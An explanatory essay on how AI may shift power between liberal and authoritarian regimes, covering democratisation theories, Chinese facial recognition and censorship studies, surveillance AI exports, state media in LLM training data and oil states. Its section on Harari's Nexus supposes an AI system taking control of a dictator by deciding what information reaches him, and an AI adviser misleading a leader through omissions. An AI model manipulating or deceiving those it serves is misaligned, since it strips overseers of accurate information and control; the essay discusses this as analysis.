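# How AI may change political regimes, and what regime type means for international AI institutions

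## Kinds of regime and why rulers share power

A state's regime type is how its rulers gain and lose power, and what constrains them while they hold it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change regimes because it can do work that governments have so far needed people to do, such as watching a population, assessing taxes or fighting. Researchers disagree about whether this will help liberal or authoritarian governments. A related question is which governments can make and keep agreements with one another about AI, since how far a government's promise can be trusted depends partly on who can hold that government to it. Answering both questions requires distinguishing between kinds of regime and explaining why rulers have ever given power away.

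### Four kinds of regime

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg keeps the largest global dataset on democracy, in which thousands of scholars and country experts score matters such as press censorship and the fairness of elections. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) used these scores to sort countries into four types, which V-Dem's annual reports also use.

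In a closed autocracy, no multiparty election decides who runs the country. Examples include China, a one-party state, and Morocco and Jordan, where citizens elect a parliament but a king rules. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections for the head of government and the legislature, but the rulers cheat, obstruct the opposition or restrict the press so much that voters have no fair chance of removing them. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections and protects the freedoms that make voting meaningful, chiefly speech and association. A liberal democracy meets all those conditions and also limits the government between elections through civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive (the president or prime minister and their ministries).

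Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these totals for the end of 2025:

| Regime type | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Chile |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam |

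Almost three quarters of humanity live under autocracy, compared with half in 2005. Counts of democracies and autocracies are uncertain. To qualify as a democracy, a country must, among other things, score above 0.5 on an index from 0 to 1, and any such line is somewhat arbitrary. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is 87 democracies, but 21 countries are so close to the line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, so the range is 74 to 95. Lührmann and colleagues also found that their classification disagreed with older datasets on 7 to 12 percent of cases (each case is one country in one year), mostly because theirs was stricter about manipulated elections.

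The words "democratic" and "liberal" do different jobs in these labels. How democratic a regime is depends on who chooses the rulers, and how liberal it is depends on what restrains them once they are in office. A country can have a good deal of one and little of the other. Britain after the Reform Act of 1832 had a powerful parliament and established courts, yet only 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not. The United States has lately moved in the other direction. Nord and colleagues reclassified it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025: its scores for elections held steady, while its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year. (It sits close enough to the line that it could still belong in the higher category.)

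Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and elected government for the far future, counts both elections and the separation of powers as democratic institutions. The two are still worth distinguishing when considering AI, because a government could in principle keep holding honest elections while using AI to escape the control of its courts and legislature.

### The vote as a promise

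Poorer voters tend to favour taxing the rich, so a ruling elite that extends the vote is in effect agreeing to higher taxes on itself. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that many nineteenth-century elites did so anyway because they feared revolution and nobody would have trusted a smaller concession.

An elite that fears an uprising could offer the poor money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the unrest ends. The elite lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever made it. Giving the poor the vote provides one, because once they are a majority of the electorate, they set taxes themselves and no longer have to rely on the elite's promises of future transfers.

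Acemoglu and Robinson model this with two players, a rich elite and a poor majority, over infinitely many periods. In each period, the poor have a real chance to revolt with probability q and no chance otherwise. When they have that chance, the elite can tax itself for that period and give the poor the money, or it can extend the vote permanently. D is the most that a poor person can gain from redistribution in one period. It is limited because people shift their assets into untaxed activity if taxes go too high. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next period relative to this one.

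Under democracy the poor collect D in every period, which is worth D/(1 − β) in total. If the elite keeps power and only promises to be generous, the poor collect D now and afterwards only in periods when they could revolt again, which is worth D × (1 + βq/(1 − β)). With β = 0.9, democracy is worth 10D to the poor. If they can revolt in one period out of ten (q = 0.1), the promise is worth 1.9D, and they may well prefer to revolt. If they can revolt in eight periods out of ten (q = 0.8), the promise is worth 8.2D, which may be enough to prevent a revolt without extending the vote.

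In this model, a permanently strong opposition makes democracy less likely. An elite that expects to face a revolt nearly every year will keep paying nearly every year, and everybody can see that it will. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Germany's rulers built a welfare state while the landowning oligarchy stayed in charge. All men over 25 could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and democratised sooner.

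There is decent evidence for the first half of the theory, that rulers share power because they fear revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought the reform bill to Parliament in 1831 after two decades of riots, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to gauge how threatened a government probably felt, and found robust support for the link between threat and suffrage reform.

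The second half of the argument, about redistribution, has held up less well. British taxes did rise, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent by 1927. But *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, co-written by Acemoglu, Naidu and Robinson, found that democracy does not consistently lower inequality. Inequality tends to rise after democratisation where much of the economy's structural change has already happened, where land ownership is very unequal, or where the middle class is not much richer than the poor. If the vote does not reliably bring redistribution, it is less clear why a crowd would have accepted it as a concession.

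The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and lost its republic to Louis Napoleon's coup a year later. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are now becoming more autocratic. The vote looks like a credible commitment only while it is hard to withdraw, and much of the argument about AI and regimes is about whether AI makes withdrawing it easier.

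Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women, and they call the American evidence mixed. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of how AI might undo the conditions for democracy, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That seems a poor test of this theory, because the danger it describes comes from people who can organise and act together, and gun ownership is at best a rough guide to whether they can.

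### Soldiers and political rights

Foreign enemies give a ruler another reason to share power. A big war requires many soldiers, and offering them political rights is one way to persuade them to risk their lives. Versions of this argument go back to an Athenian text of the fifth century BC.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied when rulers came to need so many soldiers. Using data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, they argue that railways made mass armies possible. Before railways, soldiers could march to a battlefield, but their food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Across the great powers, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. Revolutionary France, the usual example of a nation in arms,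 fielded some 730,000 soldiers in 1794, under 3 percent of its people. In the world wars, France mobilised more than five million, over 15 percent.

After about 1970 the trend reversed. Cruise missiles and other precision weapons let states strike from far away, and the great powers that acquired them mobilised a share of their people that was smaller by more than one percentage point. The missile result is less robust than the railway result, since it disappears when both world wars are excluded. If states granted rights in exchange for military service, ordinary men had a strong bargaining position for roughly a century, and technology strongly influenced when that period began and ended.

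It is harder to show that large armies led to votes than that railways led to large armies. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies had a larger share of their people in the military, though their armies were not larger in absolute terms. Rulers may have granted rights in exchange for military service, or people who already had rights may have been more willing to fight. Onorato and colleagues also point out that mass mobilisation does not require democracy. Equal standing may be what matters, even when few rights come with it. The Chinese communists of the 1940s, for example, recruited soldiers while land reform was stripping landlords of their privileges.

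Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the link directly by comparing the histories of conscription and democracy across countries. Conscription made a country more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were serving. They found no connection with any other part of democratisation. The need for soldiers may therefore help explain who could vote, but it does little to explain the courts, free newspapers and legislatures that restrain rulers.

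Timing is also a problem for the mass-army explanation. The age of the mass army was over by the 1970s, but democracy then spread, from 36 countries in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016 by Nord and colleagues' count. Rulers who no longer needed millions of soldiers did not promptly take back the vote. Perhaps they still needed their citizens for something else, or perhaps institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. If institutions last on their own, a government that stops needing its people because of AI may still answer to them for a long time. If democracy survived because rulers needed citizens in other ways, ending those needs could matter much more than the end of the mass army did.

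### The size of the winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow offered a more general account, known as selectorate theory, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They argue that every ruler has a winning coalition, the people whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. This may be a handful of generals in a military junta, while in a democracy it is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election. Members of the coalition come from the selectorate, which is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler.

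Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1,000 units. Divided among 10 supporters, it buys each of them private favours worth 100 units. Divided among 1,000, it buys each of them only 1 unit, which is unlikely to secure anyone's loyalty. Now suppose that the same budget, spent on clean water, would be worth 5 units to every person in the country. Supporters would prefer the water if there were more than 200 of them, because each one's share of the favours would then be worth less than 5 units. A ruler with a large coalition therefore provides public goods because they are the cheaper way to stay in office, whether or not the ruler cares about the public.

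The size of the wider pool matters because a challenger who wins will also need a coalition, but may not choose a supporter who defected from the old one. If a ruler draws 10 supporters from a pool of 100,000, each has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the next coalition. Such supporters are loyal and need little reward, which leaves more for the ruler to keep. This is one reason an electoral autocracy can suit its ruler so well. Almost everyone has a vote, so almost anyone can be replaced, but the ruler depends on the support of only a small number of people.

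The main objection concerns measurement. Nobody can observe the size of a winning coalition directly, least of all in an autocracy, and the four researchers built their measure largely from indicators of open and competitive politics that also go into indices of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in the *American Political Science Review* in 2008 that the book's statistical tests had not properly controlled for democracy, and that most of the effects credited to coalition size disappeared when this was corrected. The original team replied with new tests that, in their view, did separate the two. The theory's arithmetic is sound, but it is still hard to say whether coalition size has any real-world effects separate from those of free elections.

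### Soldiers, taxpayers and officials

These theories assume that rulers could not do without certain people, most obviously soldiers. A ruler needs soldiers to fight foreign armies and put down revolts, but they can desert, change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd.

Workers matter to rulers because their taxes fund the state. Onorato and colleagues take up an older argument that rulers can often raise more tax by asking a representative assembly to approve it than by imposing it. They found some evidence that states whose assemblies controlled taxes or spending mobilised more soldiers. Industry gave workers more leverage because factories came to need educated people. Von Knebel thinks this helped make democracy attractive to those in power, but concedes that the gains took decades and that any single factory owner would have seen little of them. The corresponding fear about AI is that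 automation would end this dependence on workers.

Theories of democracy give less attention to officials, perhaps because governments did not extend the vote to win them over. But rulers need officials to carry out orders and to raise revenue, which requires counting the population, assessing what it owes and collecting the money. Officials can also delay this work, leak it to a newspaper or refuse to do it. The statistical evidence on them is thin. Onorato and colleagues used the ability to hold a national census as a proxy for administrative capacity, and the results were weak. Officials may still be the most exposed of the three groups, because so much of their work is reading, judging and writing, which AI systems can already do.

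Rulers' dependence on a group does not always lead to freedom. Closed autocracies also need soldiers and officials, and they keep them loyal with salaries, housing and promotions. Going by the coalition arithmetic, a group's usefulness is most likely to lead to rights for everyone when the group is too large to pay off one member at a time. The history of voting rights suggests that its members must also be able to act together. Conscripts and taxpayers have met both conditions more often than civil servants.

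### Promises between states

Governments that deal with one another face much the same difficulty as the elite and the crowd, because no electorate, court or police force stands above them to enforce a bargain. International institutions fill part of this gap. They set rules that define a breach, gather and share information, and check whether members comply, which is called verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites. Some institutions can also punish breaches, as when the World Trade Organization authorises one member to retaliate against another's unlawful trade barriers. Regime type affects verification because a free press, an opposition and independent courts, which closed autocracies lack, may expose cheating that inspectors would miss. It also affects credible commitment. A leader who answers to voters may face audience costs, the political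 damage at home from breaking a public promise, but voters can also replace that leader with someone who never made the promise, and inspectors cannot check in advance what the next government will do.

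## AI surveillance and censorship in China

In 2018 two writers made influential versions of the claim that AI favours autocracies. One was the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in an Atlantic essay called "Why Technology Favors Tyranny". He argued that dictatorships concentrate information and decisions in one place, while democracies spread them across many people and institutions. Concentration was a handicap in the twentieth century because no central office could make sense of everything it collected. Harari thought AI might make it an advantage, because machines can analyse enormous amounts of information in one place and machine learning usually improves with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts a billion people in one database may therefore get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and holds partial records on a million.

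Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who writes about technology and strategy, argued in Foreign Affairs that AI would let autocrats keep control without giving up economic growth. Autocrats have often had to choose between the two, because the free flow of information that makes a country richer also helps opponents organise. With AI, Wright argued, they could censor selectively and predict who was likely to cause trouble, much as an online shop predicts what a customer will buy. He expected this "digital authoritarianism" to become a serious rival to liberal democracy.

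China is the obvious place to test these claims, which is why Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) chose it in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an assessment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The government has facial recognition cameras across its cities and automated filters on social media, and no opposition party or independent court can make it remove them. Harari's original point was about whether AI helps such a government understand its people, but there is better evidence on whether AI helps it suppress protest.

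### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful study of AI and protest. It compares Chinese prefectures, the level of local government below the province, quarter by quarter. It covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. From almost three million government contracts in the finance ministry's records, it identifies 28,023 between public security bodies, such as police departments, and facial recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The study also uses the official register of new software to track what the country's 7,837 facial recognition companies were producing.

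Local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture per quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software analyses.

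This pattern might not be causal, because a fast-growing city could have both more protests and more money for technology. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather to predict unrest. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, from the weather station nearest to each prefecture, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it helped predict unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. This suggests that when people in many places were ready to protest, local conditions helped determine where they did.

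The researchers then looked only at the part of unrest that the weather explained. Weather gives police no direct reason to buy software, so if purchases rise after unrest that the weather brought on, the unrest is probably the cause. Measured this way, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method would fail if bad weather changed police purchases in some other way, such as by reducing local tax revenue, but controlling for local income and revenue did not change the result.

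Finding out whether the purchases reduced later unrest was harder. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more of the technology. Their main estimate amounts to this:

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (stock of police facial recognition)

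The weather, the unrest and the stock are all measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-unit rise in protest-friendly weather brings 0.92 units more unrest. In a prefecture whose stock is one unit above average, the same rise brings 0.69 units, a quarter less. When facial recognition and cameras were measured together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, so identifying people seems to matter more than filming them.

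Several checks support this reading. If the real cause were a competent or technology-minded local government, facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools should also have weakened the link between weather and unrest, but it did not do so significantly. A history of unrest did not weaken the link either, and neither did having local leaders with good chances of promotion, who might have had more reason to keep order.

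The finding that facial recognition reduces unrest is less solid than the finding that unrest leads to purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Police forces also choose how much facial recognition to buy, even though they don't choose the weather. A force that buys a lot of it may also recruit more informers or detain more organisers, and the checks would not necessarily detect that. The unrest figures also depend on news reports. Beraja and colleagues point out that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But a protest that police break up before anyone reports it would not be in the data.

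The study also cannot show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power. It covers local incidents up to 2020, most of which probably never threatened the regime, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Carrozza and colleagues note that protests have kept increasing according to the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts them. Both findings can be true, because the technology could prevent some protests while unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution cause more. Still, a very large surveillance system has not stopped people from protesting. In late 2022, demonstrations against Covid lockdowns spread across the country, and some protesters openly criticised the national leadership.

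A smaller finding in *AI-tocracy* is that police departments were hiring fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence that AI is replacing the people rulers need to enforce their orders. But the finding covers only new recruits, and the system still relies on a great many people. Carrozza and colleagues describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations that monitored daily life long before there were smart cameras.

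### Police contracts and the AI industry

Economists have often argued that autocracies are bad at innovation, partly because people have less reason to build a successful company if the ruler can seize it. Facial recognition may be an exception, because the ruler needs the product. Beraja and colleagues tracked companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies each released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for governments.

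The likely reason is that a police contract can give a company access to street video and other government data, which it can use to train software for other customers. To check that the benefit did not come just from having a government client, the study compared these companies with others that had won contracts from non-police agencies in the same kinds of places. The police contractors gained almost 10 more products than the others. After adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to about four, and in one version of the test it was no longer statistically significant. The data explanation is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

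Winning a police contract also made a company 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large difference given that only about 1 percent of the companies with these contracts exported. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out. The study covers only facial recognition, so it cannot show whether the contracts drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

Beraja and colleagues use the word "AI-tocracy" for a regime in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts improve the technology, and the better technology helps to suppress unrest. They have decent evidence for each link in this cycle separately, but they did not observe the cycle for long enough to know whether it sustains itself. Their findings also do not imply that autocracies will out-innovate democracies in general. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja said that the study does not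 contradict earlier research linking democratic institutions to growth.

### Exports to other governments

If China's government has helped to create better surveillance technology, other rulers can buy it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215. The two countries sold to different customers, as the averages for the 100 largest economies show:

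| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of every kind, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or an autocracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no such pattern. Surveillance AI was the only advanced technology that China sold disproportionately to weak democracies and autocracies.

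Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, measured partly by whether the government harassed the opposition. This does not prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government that has decided to crack down might both buy cameras and rig an election. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no comparable decline, which suggests that the technology's effect depends heavily on existing institutions.

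The sales data have gaps because they come largely from company announcements, and a company may not disclose an embarrassing customer. Beraja and colleagues found similar results when they left American exports out of the comparison, which is reassuring. They knew the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so their figures are mostly counts of contracts, which may differ greatly in size.

Carrozza and colleagues think that AI surveillance may matter more in the importing countries than in China. China built its system over decades, on top of an older system of human monitoring. A government without that history can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package, which a later government would find difficult to remove. Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, which are not closed autocracies, have all shown interest. This seems right as a warning about countries where democracy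 is already weakening. But if neighbourhood committees and local officials do much of the monitoring in China, a government that buys only the technology will get much less control than China has.

### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data a government collects, a problem he calls the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" (summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). He disputes the assumption in Harari's 2018 argument that a government that collects more data will learn more from it.

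To recognise posts that criticise the government, censorship software must be trained on many examples of both critical and harmless posts. But people who fear punishment change what they write. Suppose 100 people in a town are angry with the government. If they are not afraid, they write 100 angry posts that can be used to train the software. If they are afraid, perhaps 70 write nothing, 20 post praise they do not mean, and 10 complain in puns. The software then has only 10 critical posts to learn from, with puns that will soon change, and its training data also includes 20 posts from angry people who appear content.

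A ruler could get better data by punishing people less, but then more people would read the criticism. More repression keeps criticism out of sight but makes the software worse at finding it. The problem should be greatest in a crisis, when people stop hiding what they think and write things that were rare in the software's training data.

Yang studied the accuracy of censorship software using 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to judge political sensitivity. He found that the software became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, and that the drop was larger during crises.

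Using a real company's model makes the test realistic, but Yang's measure of what counts as sensitive therefore came from the censorship system itself. The test would miss any kind of criticism that the model missed. The study also predates today's language models, which learn from far more text and may be better at understanding puns.

Yang's finding is compatible with the evidence on facial recognition. People can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces, and the police already have photographs of nearly everyone from identity cards. Software can match a face in a crowd to a name even if people hide what they think, but it cannot reliably predict who will join the next crowd if it relies on what people write and they are not honest. The dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for Wright's hope of predicting dissent than for surveillance in general.

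A government might compensate for missing domestic data by training its software on posts from freer countries. Yang and a co-author write in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI. In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026) is more doubtful. He argues that foreign posts are only partly useful because people in China use slang and cultural references that seldom appear on Western platforms, and he cites simulations in which foreign posts did not make up for the missing data. He advises Chinese people who post on foreign platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors more examples of coded language.

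Law's examples show that the software works well when censors know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, and the colleague never received it. The software works less well when there are no words to detect, as in 2022, when protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper.

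People still do much of the censorship work. Software screens posts first, and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Law says it is unclear whether AI has made the whole system much cheaper. A Taiwanese government defence institute estimated that China spent about 1,330 billion yuan on domestic "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. The institute belongs to a rival state, and its figure covers far more than censorship. But if the estimate is roughly correct, keeping control was still very expensive after years of investment in automation.

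### AI that a dictator cannot punish

Harari later put more weight, in his 2024 book *Nexus*, on the dangers that AI poses to dictators themselves. He argued that autocracies depend on fear, and that a government can imprison a journalist to frighten others into silence but cannot do this to a chatbot. He also thought that chatbots would have trouble with official doublespeak. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and bans censorship, but Russians know not to rely on it. An AI system that had learned to respect the constitution might conclude that the government was breaking it.

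His more serious worry was that an AI system could take control of the ruler. He compared this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, decide what information reached him, which brought Sejanus close to ruling the empire. To take power in a democracy, an AI system would have to get around a legislature, courts, regional governments and a free press, while in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious man. A ruler with a very small winning coalition has few people to pay, but also few people who could notice that his information is false.

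The legal scholar Veitch (2025) partly agrees. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that the law cannot hold an autonomous AI system to account, because the system is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. In his view, authoritarian states are as exposed to this problem as democracies, while Harari thinks dictators are especially exposed.

The weak point in both arguments is that a state can control software by frightening the company that makes it. China does this systematically. Companies there must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before releasing it to the public, and the research institute CEIAS reports that they had registered 611 generative AI services by November 2025.

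*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) compared Chinese and foreign language models on 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer between 30 and 60 percent of the questions, while Western models refused at most 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate.

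Government censorship is a more likely explanation for the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models than weaker technology or different customer preferences. Pan and Xu found that the gap shrank on less sensitive questions, which should not have happened if the Chinese models were just worse in general. Their comparison cannot separate direct government orders from companies' own caution, though the effect on users is the same. The questions date from June 2023, so they cannot cover anything that has become sensitive since.

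This is fairly strong evidence against Harari's idea that chatbots will embarrass dictators by taking official promises literally. Developers seem able to train most of that out, although refusing a third of political questions is clumsy and makes the censorship obvious. It is much weaker evidence about the danger to the ruler. Refusing to discuss a banned subject is a simple task that the company can check. An AI adviser that summarised thousands of reports for a leader could mislead him by what it left out, which would be much harder for him to check.

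### State media in training data

Censorship in one country also affects AI in others. Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and a government that publishes large numbers of its own articles online and deletes criticism changes the text available to learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) traces this process in six studies, five of them about China.

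Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and another 200,000 from a state-approved study app. They then searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use to train models. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, which is only 1.6 percent of them but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking official websites.

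Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the output of commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and asked for the next ten. The models correctly completed 3 to 10 percent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases from the Chinese web. The models' training data therefore probably included state media text.

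To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, on extra Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web pages had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

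Waight and colleagues then tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75 percent of cases. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance. The pro-government bias also appeared in answers to questions from real users, and it was stronger in larger models. The team repeated several tests on the newest models in 2026 and found the same pattern.

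The final study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press was, the more a model's answers in the national language favoured the government, compared with its answers in English. This is only a correlation, and people in these countries might write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media. The Llama experiment makes state media a more convincing explanation, because the researchers controlled the training text. But it used a small model with little Chinese in its original training, and nobody outside the companies that build commercial models knows how closely their training resembles the experiment's.

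This is an advantage for the regime, because users who distrust a state newspaper may not realise that a foreign chatbot is repeating it, and experiments suggest that chatbots can change political opinions. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, but worry that governments will now try to achieve it deliberately.

### Language models and the autocrat's information problem

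Autocrats have trouble finding out what people think, because citizens are afraid to criticise and officials are afraid to report bad news. None of these studies measures whether officials who use language models know more about public opinion than officials who do not. The closest evidence is Yang's experiment, which suggests that repression makes AI less informative, but it tested software that judges whether a post is sensitive, which is a different task from finding out how people feel about a policy.

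Language models could help the government because they can read complaints, police reports and social media posts in quantities that no ministry could, and may understand slang that earlier software could not. People may also tell a chatbot things that they would not post in public. Waight and colleagues found Chinese-language users asking ChatGPT about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and a Chinese company with similar records could pass them to the government. But if users suspected that someone was reading their chats, they would probably censor themselves there too, and Yang's dilemma would return.

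The government also risks mistaking its own messaging for public opinion. If an official asks a Chinese model whether a policy is popular, the answer may draw on articles the government scripted, reworded in more natural language and with no sign of their source. The government could avoid some of this by keeping an uncensored model for its own analysts. That model would not refuse questions or answer with trained-in caution, but it would still miss opinions that people never wrote down.

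Surveillance could also make it harder for Beijing to learn about misconduct by local officials. The central government learns from local protests which officials are stealing land or ignoring pollution, and some researchers believe this is one reason Beijing has tolerated news reports about the protests. If facial recognition does prevent protests, as Beraja and colleagues found, local officials can use it to hide their failures from Beijing as well as to keep order.

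## Oil states as a model for governments that no longer need workers

The Chinese government watches its people closely, but it still needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the police. If AI systems did most of that work, a government would have less reason to keep ordinary people prosperous or give them a say in politics. No country has reached that point. The nearest comparison is an oil state, where the government gets its money from oil that only a few people help to extract.

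### The rentier state

The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi published the best-known account of rentier states in 1987. Economists use "rent" for income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Beblawi defined a rentier state as a country where rents dominate the economy and come mostly from abroad, only a small part of the population helps produce them, and the government receives most of the money.

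Rulers elsewhere have often accepted representative assemblies because they needed people to agree to taxes. A rentier state can avoid that bargain. It distributes money through government jobs, cheap fuel and free health care, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand control over government spending. The ruler can also afford to keep powerful families and the army loyal.

Beblawi thought it essential that the rent came from abroad. A domestic landlord or monopolist also collects rent, but other people in the country must produce the wealth that pays it, so the state still depends on workers. Kuwait's oil money came from foreign buyers and would have kept coming even if most Kuwaitis had not worked.

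### Oil and democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross started the modern statistical debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar link, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. This fits the theory, since farming usually takes many more people than drilling.

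Ross tested three explanations. Oil money might let governments keep taxes low and buy support, it might pay for stronger security forces, or it might make a country rich without the education and social change that usually come with growth. Ross found at least limited support for all of them.

The main objection is that oil producers differ from other countries in many ways, so comparing countries may mislead. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back about 200 years. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil. Ross and a co-author replied that Haber and Menaldo had wrongly assumed the relationship was constant throughout. Foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil until the 1970s and kept a large share of the profits. They argued that oil wealth started to hold back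 democracy only after governments nationalised the oil, just as prices soared.

The reply did not settle the matter. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several statistical methods and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three standard measures of democracy and rights. Ross (2015) notes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that hundreds of studies have examined the political effects of natural resources.

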